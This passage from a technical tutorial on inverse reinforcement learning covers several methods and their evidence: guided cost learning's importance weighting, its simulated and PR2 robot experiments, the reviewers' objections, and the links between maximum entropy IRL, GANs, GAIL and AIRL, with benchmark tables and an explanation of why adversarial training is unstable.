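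The advantage of the average density is easiest to see when one sampler is too narrow. Suppose an early controller is uniform over the four trajectories, and a later one produces A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. At θ = 1, a draw of B from the later controller has a weight of 0.368/0.01, or 37, under that controller's own density, but only 0.368/0.13, or 2.8, under the average density. With one draw from each controller, using the average density reduces the standard deviation of Ẑ from 2.0 to 0.5. Llorente and Martino report that the average density gives a variance at least as low as any other valid weighting, and that using each controller's own density takes the least computation but performs worst.

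All the controllers act on the same robot, so the unknown transition probabilities are a common factor of every term in the average and cancel, as they did for a single sampler. The implementation has to keep every old controller and evaluate each run under all of them. For 100 runs and 20 controllers, that is 2,000 evaluations, which take far less time than the robot's motion.

Each source's weight in the average should match its share of the runs in the pool. The formula with 1/k assumes that every source contributed the same number of runs, which holds for controllers that each made five. If 20 demonstrations are added to the pool as one more source, that source should get four times the weight of a controller.

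### The density of the demonstrations

The demonstrations in the background set also need weights, so Finn and colleagues approximate their unknown density with a single Gaussian over trajectories. This density must be defined over the same variables as the controllers' densities. If it includes the states, the controllers' densities must include the fitted dynamics, or the average will combine densities on different scales.

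A single Gaussian describes the demonstrations poorly when they fall into groups. Suppose half of them pass one metre to the left of an obstacle and the other half pass one metre to the right, each group with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The fitted Gaussian peaks at the obstacle, and its density at the actual routes is about eight times too low. If the controllers rarely take these routes, the demonstrations get weights up to eight times too large, so they dominate the estimate of Z, and the gradient contains little information from the robot's own runs.

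*A Connection* suggests using the current model, exp(−c)/Z, as the estimate of the demonstrations' density. This avoids the Gaussian assumption and leads to the classifier form of the method, but the estimate is only as good as the current cost.

### The consistency test

Finn and colleagues also used their point-mass experiment to test whether these parts together recover a known answer. They drew 40 demonstrations from four known linear-Gaussian trajectory distributions, each with trajectories that travel to the origin from a different starting point. In a system this simple, the method can learn the exact cost, so any error comes from the sampling, the weights or the optimisation.

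| Version | Mean of the learned trajectories | Variance | Divergence from the truth, summed over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density for the demonstrations' weights | Close to the truth | Close to the truth | 230.66 |
| Estimated density | Close to the truth | Close to the truth | 272.71 |
| No importance weights | Similar | Much too large | Shown only in a graph |
| No entropy term | Similar | Zero | Shown only in a graph |

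Estimating the demonstrations' density raised the divergence by only 18%, but these demonstrations are Gaussian for each starting point. Finn and colleagues call the best result very close to the true distribution. Its divergence is 2.3 per time step, which in one dimension would correspond to a mean off by about two standard deviations. With several state variables the error in each is smaller, but the match is not exact.

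Both failures follow from the mathematics. Without the entropy term, repeated updates shrink the sampler onto a single trajectory, as in the table for trajectory A. The excess variance without weights can be shown in one dimension, where the expert's distribution has precision Λ (one divided by the variance) and the sampler's has precision λ. An unweighted fit sets the cost so that q(τ) exp(−c(τ)) matches the expert, which gives exp(−c) a precision of Λ − λ. The controller update then pulls the sampler towards exp(−c). The sampler and exp(−c) can match only when λ = Λ − λ, so λ is half of Λ and the sampler's variance is twice the expert's. The pool in the experiment also contained demonstrations and older runs, so the factor would differ, but the direction of the error is the same.

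This is strong evidence against leaving out the weights, as the path-integral methods did, at least when the sampler adapts. However, it comes from one toy system with smooth dynamics.

### Symptoms to watch for

All four versions got the mean roughly right, so checking only the average path, or whether the point reached the origin, would not have revealed a problem with either of the broken ones. A useful check compares the spread of the controller's runs with the spread of the demonstrations at each time step, with both starting from the same state. If the runs shared one start but the demonstrations had many, a correct controller would look too narrow.

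| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Runs follow the demonstrations' average but are nearly identical | The entropy term is missing or too weak | Check that the action noise equals Q_uu⁻¹ and that the modified cost uses 1 + η |
| Runs have the right average but vary much more than the demonstrations | Missing or wrong importance weights | Fit a problem with a known density, with and without the weights |
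| Demonstrations hold almost all the weight in every batch | The sampler has not reached their region, or their estimated density is too low | Look for separate groups of demonstrations; start the controller from the demonstrations |
| All runs take one route while the demonstrations take several | A single Gaussian controller has settled on one low-cost region | Train one controller for each route and pool the runs |
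| The cost of new runs rises after each controller update | A sign error, or a step too large for the fitted dynamics | Check for "min" in the objective; reduce ε or collect more runs per round |

The last symptom shows up only when runs are compared under a fixed cost function. The learned cost changes every round and its overall level is arbitrary, so the average cost, measured each round with that round's own cost function, can rise while the controller improves. Scoring the runs from before and after an update with the same saved cost function avoids this problem.

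## Testing the method in simulation and on a real robot

The point-mass test had a known answer. On harder tasks, three in simulation and two on a real robot, Finn and colleagues instead measured whether the learned behaviour worked. The experiments date from 2016 and used small networks, but the gap they showed between learning a policy and learning a cost remains in newer methods.

### The simulated tasks

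Three tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the simplest, a point moves around obstacles in two dimensions. Its dynamics are linear, but the cost has a complicated shape. In the next, a three-link arm reaches for a goal in a plane, again with obstacles. The hardest is peg insertion with a seven-joint arm. The hole is 10 cm deep, and its position varies within a 10 cm square on the table.

Finn and colleagues generated the simulated demonstrations with policies they had trained on a known cost, using Levine and Abbeel's 2014 method. Guided cost learning trains its controller with the same method, so the controller could learn the expert's behaviour, which isn't guaranteed when the demonstrations come from a human.

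| Task | State variables | Demonstrations, according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | 40, from 32 starting positions |
| Three-link reaching | 10 | 20, from 12 starting positions |
| Peg insertion | 26 | 20, from 16 conditions |
| Dish placing (real robot) | 32 | 20, for 9 positions along the rack |
| Pouring (real robot) | 40 | 30, each with the cup in a different place |

The main text gives different numbers, with 20 to 32 demonstrations for the simulated tasks and 25 to 30 for the real ones. The 32 may be the number of starting positions for navigation, but nothing similar explains the 20 dish demonstrations. The discrepancy matters little for comparing the methods, but it leaves unclear how many demonstrations the dish task needs.

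Finn and colleagues compared their method, guided cost learning, with the relative entropy method of Boularias and colleagues and the path-integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, the only earlier methods they knew of that could handle unknown dynamics. Both earlier methods had used linear costs. Finn and colleagues gave them neural network costs too, so that any advantage of guided cost learning could not come from the network alone.

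The researchers tested every method from four arbitrarily chosen states per task. Each baseline received a fixed set of background samples from the test condition, generated by a controller that either explored at random around the starting state or tracked the average demonstration. After fitting a cost, the baselines needed further runs to train a policy on it, which the published sample counts exclude. The count for guided cost learning includes the runs that trained its policy, five per round, so the comparison favours the baselines.

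Guided cost learning still did better overall, most clearly on the more complex tasks. The relative entropy method was the better of the two baselines. Finn and colleagues plot the remaining distance or cost against the number of samples, and the baselines generally do not improve as samples are added.

### Why more samples did not help the baselines

Finn and colleagues attribute the baselines' results to each baseline drawing all its samples from the same distribution. Suppose a random controller brings the peg close to the hole once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once is 0.5% with 50 runs and only 1% with 100. Guided cost learning instead changes the controller so that such runs become common.

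A controller that tracks the average demonstration reaches the right region, but running it more gives no information about other regions, where a neural network can assign almost any cost.

This becomes a problem when a policy is optimised on the finished cost. Suppose we add a fifth trajectory, E, to the earlier A to D, and that in E the peg comes to rest beside the hole. The sampler never produces E, and the fitted network gives costs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 to A, B, C and D but, by accident, −1 to E. A policy optimiser minimises the cost, so it finds E, and drawing another thousand samples of B, C and D does not correct the error.

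In guided cost learning, the controller would also move towards E, but the resulting run would join the pool. In a background batch with one of each trajectory and equal sampling factors, E would have a weight of

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.70.

The next gradient step would therefore mainly raise the cost of E. Policy optimisation exposes errors in the cost, and the cost update then corrects them.

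The experiments did not test an intermediate option, Aghasadeghi and Bretl's procedure, which adds the optimal trajectory to the samples after each fit. That procedure would also find trajectories like E. The comparison therefore shows that the samples have to follow the changing cost, but not that this requires updating the controller a little at a time.

### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

The real-robot experiments used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with torques sent directly to the arm's seven joints. People demonstrated each task by guiding the arm. Guided cost learning and the relative entropy baseline used a neural network cost with the same regularisers, and both started from a controller that roughly tracked the average demonstration.

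In the dish task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a rack. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up in the correct slot unbroken. The demonstrations covered nine positions along 43 cm of rack, and the robot trained at a tenth position between them. Finn and colleagues had also tried to write a cost for this task by hand, but the robot learned a fast, aggressive motion from it and cracked a plate. This was only one attempt, but it shows why someone might prefer to learn the cost from demonstrations.

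In the pouring task, the robot had to carry a cup of 15 almonds upright to a second cup and then pour them in. The second cup stood somewhere in a 28 by 13 cm rectangle, and the robot could locate it only through visual features learned from camera images. The score was the percentage of almonds that landed in the second cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and cost | Method | Result | Runs used to learn the cost |
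|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | Relative entropy | 0% | 100 |
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | 100% | 90 |
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning, new policy on the learned cost | 100% | 90 |
| Pouring, neural network | Relative entropy | 10% | 150 for each cup position |
| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | 84.7% | 75 and 130 |
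| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning, new policy on the learned cost | 34% | 75 and 130 |
| Pouring, affine | Relative entropy | 0% | 150 |
| Pouring, affine | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | 0% | 120 |

At five seconds per run, 90 runs add up to seven and a half minutes of motion, not counting the time to reset the plate. This is very little for a method that learns both a cost and a torque controller.

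The published table labels all these figures success rates, which is misleading for pouring. A score of 84.7% means that on average 12.7 of the 15 almonds reached the cup, and 34% means about five. The lower score could come from a policy that always spills two thirds of the almonds, or from one that pours perfectly a third of the time and misses completely otherwise. The table also omits the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 100% for the dish is.

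The affine cost omits the hidden layers, which makes it quadratic in the network's inputs. It probably fails at pouring because a quadratic cannot express how the best tilt depends on the distance to the target. If the lowest-cost tilt is zero at the start and full at the target, a quadratic cost makes it change in proportion to the distance in between. The cup would be half tilted halfway there, and the almonds would fall on the table. A network with hidden layers can represent a cost that keeps the cup upright until the last few centimetres.

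The robot results do not include the starting controller or any method that simply copies the demonstrated actions, so it is unclear how much of the 84.7% came from learning a cost. If the starting controller tracked an average over 30 cup positions, it would have poured towards the middle of the rectangle, so it cannot have been enough by itself. But the experiment does not show whether a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, with the same visual features, would have done nearly as well.

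### A working policy with a local cost

The table's most informative comparison is between the two pouring policies from guided cost learning. The policy trained alongside the cost delivered 84.7% of the almonds. When Finn and colleagues kept the cost and optimised a new policy on it, the new policy delivered only 34%. They concluded that for complex motions the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost.

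The baseline, the relative entropy method, does not train a policy alongside its cost, so its 10% success rate came from optimising a policy on a finished cost. The comparable figure for guided cost learning is 34%, not the 84.7% achieved by the policy trained alongside the cost. Guided cost learning therefore learned a better cost than the baseline, but neither cost was good enough for pouring. On the dish task, the same comparison gives 100% for guided cost learning and 0% for the baseline.

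The authors hypothesize that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the ways a task can vary. Training at a new cup position gives the robot runs from that position, including failures, and these help the network learn which differences matter. The authors did not test this explanation separately.

The controller's small steps probably help too. In each round, the cost only has to rank behaviours close to those the robot has just tried, and the next runs expose any mistakes. Training a new policy on a frozen cost leaves such mistakes uncorrected. The new policy also has more to learn, since the authors describe reoptimisation as starting from scratch, whereas joint training began near the average demonstration. Some of the gap between 84.7% and 34% may therefore reflect a harder starting point rather than a bad cost.

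The dish cost may have been easier to reuse because the engineer had solved part of the generalisation problem by choosing the input coordinates. The network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so a cost learned for one slot also applied to the others. In the pouring task, the network had to work out the relation between the gripper and the cup from visual features.

Finn and colleagues suggested training policies on a series of new task instances until the pooled runs cover enough of the state space to learn a global cost. More varied expert data can also help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the dynamics under which to collect demonstrations, so they need fewer to learn a reward that transfers.

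### Measuring the cost separately from the policy

The 34% result combines two changes, a new policy and what the paper describes as new cup positions. A cost could fail this test because it does not carry over to other positions, or because it cannot train a policy from scratch at any position. Telling these apart requires training a new policy on the frozen cost under the original conditions, and the paper does not report that result separately.

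In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Their *sampler* is the policy trained alongside the reward, and their *relearner* is a newly initialised policy trained on the frozen reward. They scored both on the true reward. On a simulated running robot, they increased the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The samplers got better, but the relearners got worse.

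McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler mostly behaves well, so the data contain little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy needs that information because it starts out behaving badly. Guided cost learning keeps its early runs, which should reduce the problem, although a controller that starts near the demonstrations may not produce many truly bad runs. The effect is not universal, since it did not show up clearly in McKinney and colleagues' small grid problems.

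Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) trained a standard inverse reinforcement learning method on 100 expert trajectories per task, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same simulated environment. On a four-legged robot, the new policy ended with a negative true reward. On three other robots, it stopped improving well below the expert's level. Like guided cost learning, the method makes a small policy update after each reward update, so the poor pouring result might have occurred even if the cup had stayed in place.

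A failed reoptimisation may also be caused by the optimiser, which can be checked by running the same optimiser on the true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. Optimising the true reward gave a score of 315.5, compared with 130.3 for their learned reward, so the optimiser could have done better with a better reward. They also tested an imitation policy from the undamaged robot without retraining it, and it scored −58.8. Comparing this score with the learned reward's shows whether retraining on the learned reward works better than reusing the old policy.

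| Measurement | What it shows | Result on the PR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policy, where it trained | Whether the whole method produces working behaviour | Dish 100%, pouring 84.7% |
| New policy on the frozen cost, same conditions | Whether the cost works without the policy it trained with | Not reported separately |
| New policy on the frozen cost, new conditions | Whether the cost carries over | Dish 100%, pouring 34% |
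| Old policy, new conditions, no retraining | Whether the change was large enough to require a cost | Not reported |
| New policy on the true cost | Whether the optimiser can solve the task | Not possible, as the true cost is unknown |

When the true cost is unknown, one can replace the last test by using the frozen cost to score runs of both the jointly trained policy and the new one at the same cup position. If the new policy has the lower cost but spills more almonds, the frozen cost rewards the wrong behaviour. If it has the higher cost, the optimiser has failed to find the better, lower-cost behaviour. This needs only a few runs of each policy and would have clarified the pouring result a good deal.

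One can also test a cost on demonstrations not used to fit it. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (2020) does this in a simulated comparison with Abbeel and Ng's method. It fits a cost to one demonstration of reaching or placing and evaluates it on five others. For a neural network cost, the test should include bad runs too, because otherwise a network that assigns everything a low cost would pass.

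### The reviewers' doubts

The three ICML reviewers raised several of these issues before publication. The published experiments do not resolve the objection that the networks were too shallow to be called "deep". According to the appendix, the robot tasks used smaller networks than the peg task, with a single hidden layer of 64 or 80 units.

Another reviewer thought the paper combined known components with little scientific novelty and would suit a robotics conference better. This reviewer asked whether policy learning was necessary, or whether an earlier method with a nonlinear cost would be enough. The published comparisons largely show that policy learning was necessary, because the baselines had neural network costs and still failed. But the baselines also differ from guided cost learning in other ways, such as how they weight samples, so the cleanest test would have been to run guided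 cost learning with its controller frozen after the first round.

The same reviewer wanted a scientific justification for the claim that the policy can work when the cost fails, and asked whether the result would hold on other problems. The paper gives only the hypothesis about task variation. Sapora and colleagues have since found a similar gap on several simulated robots, though with a different algorithm.

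The remaining reviewer, who admitted to not being an expert in the field, found the evaluation convincing but wondered whether alternating between cost and policy updates could get stuck in a local optimum. The published paper does not rule this out. The reviewer also noticed that starting from the demonstrations seemed to give less variable results than starting at random, but a higher final cost. One would expect this if the starting point determined which optimum the method reached, although four test states are too few to be sure. The published version does not explain the difference.

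This reviewer also asked why the robot results for the relative entropy method were missing. The final table includes them, and without them the experiments would have provided much less evidence about whether policy learning was needed.

A later comparison by Fu and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, also leaves the question of local optima open. They wrote that methods of this kind needed domain-specific regularisation and were inefficient because they worked with whole trajectories. But they tested a classifier-based variant of guided cost learning, without the 2016 controller update. The variant failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks, which they attributed to the classifier overfitting.

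## Training the cost as a classifier

Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine proved in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that fitting a maximum entropy cost with an adaptive sampler amounts to training a generative adversarial network, as long as its classifier has a particular form. Fu and colleagues tested a classifier-based variant of guided cost learning based on this proof.

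A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives. The *generator* turns random noise into samples, such as images. The *discriminator* is a classifier that receives real examples and generated ones in equal numbers and outputs D, its probability that an example is real. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's updates lower its classification loss,

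L_D = −E_real[log D] − E_gen[log(1 − D)],

and the generator's updates raise D on the generated samples. If the real examples have density p and the generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q). Once the two distributions match, this is ½ everywhere. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real examples, the policy is the generator, and its runs are the generated samples.

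### The cost inside the discriminator

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q) from examples. But the engineer can compute q(τ) for a policy, so that part needs no learning. *A Connection* therefore fills in the known q and uses the maximum entropy model for p:

D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

Training adjusts only the cost c and the number Z. The log-odds, log[D/(1 − D)], equal −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). The code is a standard binary classifier with −log Z as its bias, except that it subtracts log q(τ) before the final sigmoid.

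In the four-trajectory example at θ = 1, trajectory A has a model probability of 0.657, and a uniform sampler draws it with probability 0.25. The classifier's output for A is 0.657/(0.657 + 0.25), or about 0.72.

| Trajectory | Model probability | Sampling probability | Discriminator output | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.657 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.242 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −1.03 |
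| D | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −3.03 |

This discriminator is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals the demonstrations' true density, regardless of the policy. The correct cost therefore stays the same as the policy improves, whereas an ordinary discriminator has to change with every policy update. *A Connection* suggests that this independence may make training considerably more stable.

### Why the classifier fits the maximum entropy model

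Let μ be the even mixture of demonstrations and policy runs, and let

m(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)

be the density that the model assigns to this mixture. Then D = exp(−c)/(2Zm) and 1 − D = q/(2m). Substituting these into the discriminator's loss gives

L_D = E_demo[c] + log Z + 2 E_μ[log m] + terms that contain neither c nor Z.

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(−c)/m].

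This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, computed from a background set that is half demonstrations and half policy runs. Because exp(−c)/(Zm) is twice the discriminator's output, the equation also means that the average output over the background set is ½, which is the share of demonstrations in it. Training the discriminator's bias until the average output matches that share therefore estimates the partition function.

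The derivative with respect to the cost's parameters is

∇L_D = E_demo[∇c] − E_μ[exp(−c) ∇c / (Zm)].

The maximum entropy loss, estimated from the same mixed set, is E_demo[c] + log E_μ[exp(−c)/m]. Its gradient, with m held fixed, is

E_demo[∇c] − E_μ[exp(−c) ∇c / m] / E_μ[exp(−c)/m].

The denominator is the best Z, so the two gradients are equal.

That leaves the policy. GAN practitioners use two standard losses for the generator, log(1 − D) and −log D, and the proof uses their sum:

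E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c] + E_q[log q] + log Z.

This is expected cost minus entropy, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. Guided cost learning trains its sampler on the same objective. For the uniform sampler in the table, the average log odds is −0.78, which is the negative of the divergence given earlier between that sampler and the model.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a generator whose density can be computed. Most image generators don't meet this condition, but a controller with known action probabilities does. The unknown dynamics cancel in the discriminator D, as they did in the importance weights, so the result has the same bias towards gambles as the trajectory-level model.

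The proof also treats m as a constant when it differentiates the maximum entropy loss, although m contains the cost. This is reasonable because m only corrects for how the samples were drawn. An implementation of that loss that differentiates through m would multiply each trajectory's contribution to the background term by 1 − D, so trajectory A, where D is 0.72, would keep only 28% of its contribution.

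The most questionable assumption is that the current model can replace the demonstrations' density. This is false before the fit has converged. With the demonstrations A, A, A and B and a uniform sampler, the best Z at θ = 1 is 1.72, but the true value is 1.52. Training θ and Z together gives θ ≈ 1.71, while maximum likelihood gives 1.54. Some error remains even at the optimum because a cost with one feature cannot reproduce the demonstrated frequencies exactly.

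### Fixed noise and a moving sampler

The classifier p/(p + q) is older than GANs. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used it in 2010 for *noise-contrastive estimation*, which fits a density model by training it to separate data from artificial noise. *f-GAN* (2016) describes this as a GAN with a fixed generator, typically a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), noise-contrastive estimation learns a density inside the discriminator, while a GAN learns a sampler. Training the structured discriminator with a policy produces both a density and a sampler, so the user gets a cost and a controller.

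Goodfellow (2014) explains in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* that fixed noise works poorly when it is easy to recognise, because a model can separate structured data from crude noise without learning much about the data. Goodfellow also analysed the opposite extreme, in which the current model is copied after every update to serve as the noise, and proved that the expected gradient is then half the maximum likelihood gradient.

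The four trajectories confirm this. If the sampler matches the model at θ = 1, the classifier's gradient is ½(0.25 − 0.468) = −0.109, half the −0.218 from the original calculation. If the sampler continues to match the model as θ changes, θ settles at the maximum likelihood value of 1.54 instead of 1.71. Improving the policy therefore removes an error in the fitted cost as well as reducing the noise in the estimate. In practice, the policy matches the model only approximately.

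### Imitation without a usable cost

Ho and Ermon (2016) reached a similar algorithm in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by asking why anyone who only wants a policy should learn a cost. Their analysis uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting less. They proved that fitting an unrestricted cost under the maximum causal entropy model, then training a policy on it, yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The cost acts as a set of multipliers that enforce this match, as θ did for the features.

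Exact matching is useless with a few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair that does not appear in them, which is most pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty on the cost that turns the problem into minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Up to a constant, this divergence is the best score a classifier can achieve at telling the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's.

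The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between a gradient step on an ordinary discriminator and a policy step that limits how much the policy can change. It needs neither a model of the dynamics nor hand-chosen features. In Rawat and Rust's statistical interpretation, the discriminator automatically selects the quantities whose averages should match, whereas Abbeel and Ng had to choose those quantities themselves.

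Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with nearly every number of demonstrations tested. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number tested, while copying the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching with a two-joint arm. Training GAIL took about as many runs as training the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that guided cost learning uses fewer runs, but pointed out that it relies on dynamics that local linear models can approximate.

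GAIL does not produce a cost function that can be reused after training. Its discriminator compares the expert with the current policy, so its log odds measure only how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the policy does. When the policy matches the expert, the ideal output is ½ for every pair, which gives a new policy no signal favoring one action over another. Fu and colleagues call such a discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

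The structured discriminator also outputs ½ at the end of training, but its log odds are −c − log Z − log q. When these are zero, c equals −log q − log Z, so the cost still ranks the trajectories. Knowing q makes it possible to separate the expert's preferences from the policy's current behavior.

Saving an earlier GAIL discriminator does not solve the problem. Its scores reflect the mistakes of the policy at that point in training, which is why Ho and Ermon call it a local cost function. Rawat and Rust point out that the scores also depend on the training environment, because occupancy measures depend on the dynamics.

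Still, a discriminator can contain useful information even when it is a bad reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL to play a table-top game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. It played poorly, but the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance between the peg and the ball grew. The engineers had already put a matching term into the expert's reward by hand. A discriminator might therefore help engineers choose features, although in this example they already knew the feature was useful.

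### From whole trajectories to single steps

*A Connection* contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to implement its whole-trajectory classifier, which failed. They blamed both overfitting and the high variance of estimates that use entire trajectories.

A classifier trained on whole trajectories has only one positive example per demonstration. With fifty demonstrations, a neural network can easily memorise all fifty examples, even though each consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If each demonstration has 100 steps, a classifier trained on single steps has 5,000 positive examples, though neighbouring steps are similar.

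The outputs also become extreme. If the log odds average 0.1 per step, the output for a single step is 0.52, but over 100 steps the log odds add up to 10 and the output is 0.99995. The discriminator then learns almost nothing from that trajectory. The policy also gets just one score for the entire run, with no indication of which of the 100 actions was responsible.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, or AIRL, uses the same form of discriminator for single steps:

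D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here f is a learned reward, so higher values are better, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. There is no separate Z because f can absorb any normalising constant during training.

The policy's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Summed over a run, its expected value is the learned reward plus the policy's entropy, so the policy has the same kind of objective as before. The background section of Fu and colleagues' paper misprints this reward as log(1 − D) − log D, which would train the policy to behave as little like the expert as possible. Their algorithm and appendix have the correct version.

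For example, in the earlier choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble with an expected cost of 5, the expert takes the sure option 73% of the time under the maximum causal entropy model. The table gives the optimal discriminator's output for a policy that still chooses at random.

| Option | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | Discriminator output | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
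| Sure cost | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Gamble | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.62 |

The rewards push the policy towards the sure option until the policy also chooses that option 73% of the time. The classifier then outputs ½ for both options, and both rewards are zero. But f is still log 0.73 for the sure option and log 0.27 for the gamble, a difference of 1, which is the true difference in expected cost.

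In a task with many steps, f converges to the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the expert's average in that state, counting all later consequences. The advantage is enough to imitate the expert, but it is not the immediate reward, and it depends on the dynamics that determine those consequences. Fu and colleagues also developed a version that separates out a state-only reward, which can be reused in other environments.

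The theory for single steps is weaker than the proof for whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's gradient is proportional to the maximum entropy gradient if the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are undiscounted, f is already an advantage function and the policy is optimal for f. Because f is not guaranteed to be an advantage function during training, they treat the result as an intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof of convergence. The result also does not cover discounted rewards, though practitioners routinely use AIRL with them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that each discriminator update needs fresh samples from the current policy, so AIRL cannot learn from a fixed set of recordings alone.

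### Imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and the whole-trajectory classifier on four simulated tasks. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, and all used the same policy optimiser. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant (four-legged robot) | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
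| Whole-trajectory classifier | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

The whole-trajectory classifier learned almost nothing on Swimmer, where random actions scored −11.5. On Ant, where random actions scored −108.1, it closed 35% of the gap between random and expert scores, compared with 82% for AIRL and 89% for GAIL.

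AIRL and GAIL each outperformed the other on two tasks, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. This result is useful for inverse optimal control because Ho and Ermon had argued that learning a cost was an indirect and slow way to obtain a policy. Here, learning a reward as well as the policy did not reduce performance. But the policies were tested in the environment where the demonstrations were collected, so the tests provide little evidence about the quality of the reward.

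Both methods look much less reliable in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which gave each method it compared a single demonstration per task. These results are also averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926 | 997 | 991 |
| Humanoid | 5501 | 508 | 281 |
| Walker2d | 5525 | 4158 | 73 |
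| Hopper | 3633 | 3536 | 14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12266 | 1299 | 2251 |

GAIL nearly matched the expert on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but reached only 11% of the expert's reward on Half-Cheetah. AIRL did not exceed 20% on any task. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own non-adversarial method, and the batch sizes and training lengths they standardised may not have suited every baseline. The experts were also much stronger than those in the 2018 comparison. Even so, AIRL's scores on Walker2d and Hopper are too low to be explained by slightly poor tuning, and they suggest that its good results from 2018 do not carry over to very small sets of demonstrations.

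### Why adversarial training is unstable

With an exact partition function, maximum likelihood minimizes a fixed loss, so small enough steps make steady progress. In adversarial training, as in guided cost learning, the loss is not fixed, so the cost and the policy can keep changing in response to each other.

Suppose a policy steers x centimetres to the right of the expert's path, and the cost has a single weight w that penalises steering right. The cost update raises w in proportion to x, and the policy update lowers x in proportion to w. Starting from x = 1 and w = 0, the weight grows until x reaches zero. But w is then at its largest, so the policy overshoots to the left, and the process repeats in the other direction. With small alternating steps, x and w circle the solution indefinitely, and with simultaneous steps they spiral outward.

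Goodfellow warned in 2014 that GANs might oscillate in this way, because the convergence proof requires a convexity that neural networks lack. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) states that existing methods still lack rigorous guarantees for the non-convex problems typical of neural networks. It proposes a correction from control theory that stabilizes training, but the guarantee holds only near a solution.

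Training results depend heavily on how well the discriminator keeps pace with the policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that discriminators commonly become overconfident early in training and give some poor transitions scores close to one. AIRL's reward is 2.2 at an output of 0.9 but 13.8 at 0.999999, so a few such mistakes can dominate a policy update. An undertrained discriminator also causes trouble because its reward is noisy and the policy can exploit its errors. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, counters this with several discriminator steps per policy update and a store of earlier samples. It also clips rewards to a fixed range.

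The scale of the reward can drift too. *Stage Light is Sequence²* (2026) used the whole-trajectory discriminator to learn to control stage lights. The policy optimiser relied on a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. When the critic lagged behind changes in the reward's scale, it misdirected the policy updates, and the worse policy then degraded the reward. Replacing the critic with comparisons among several trajectories for the same goal made training less sensitive to the reward's scale.

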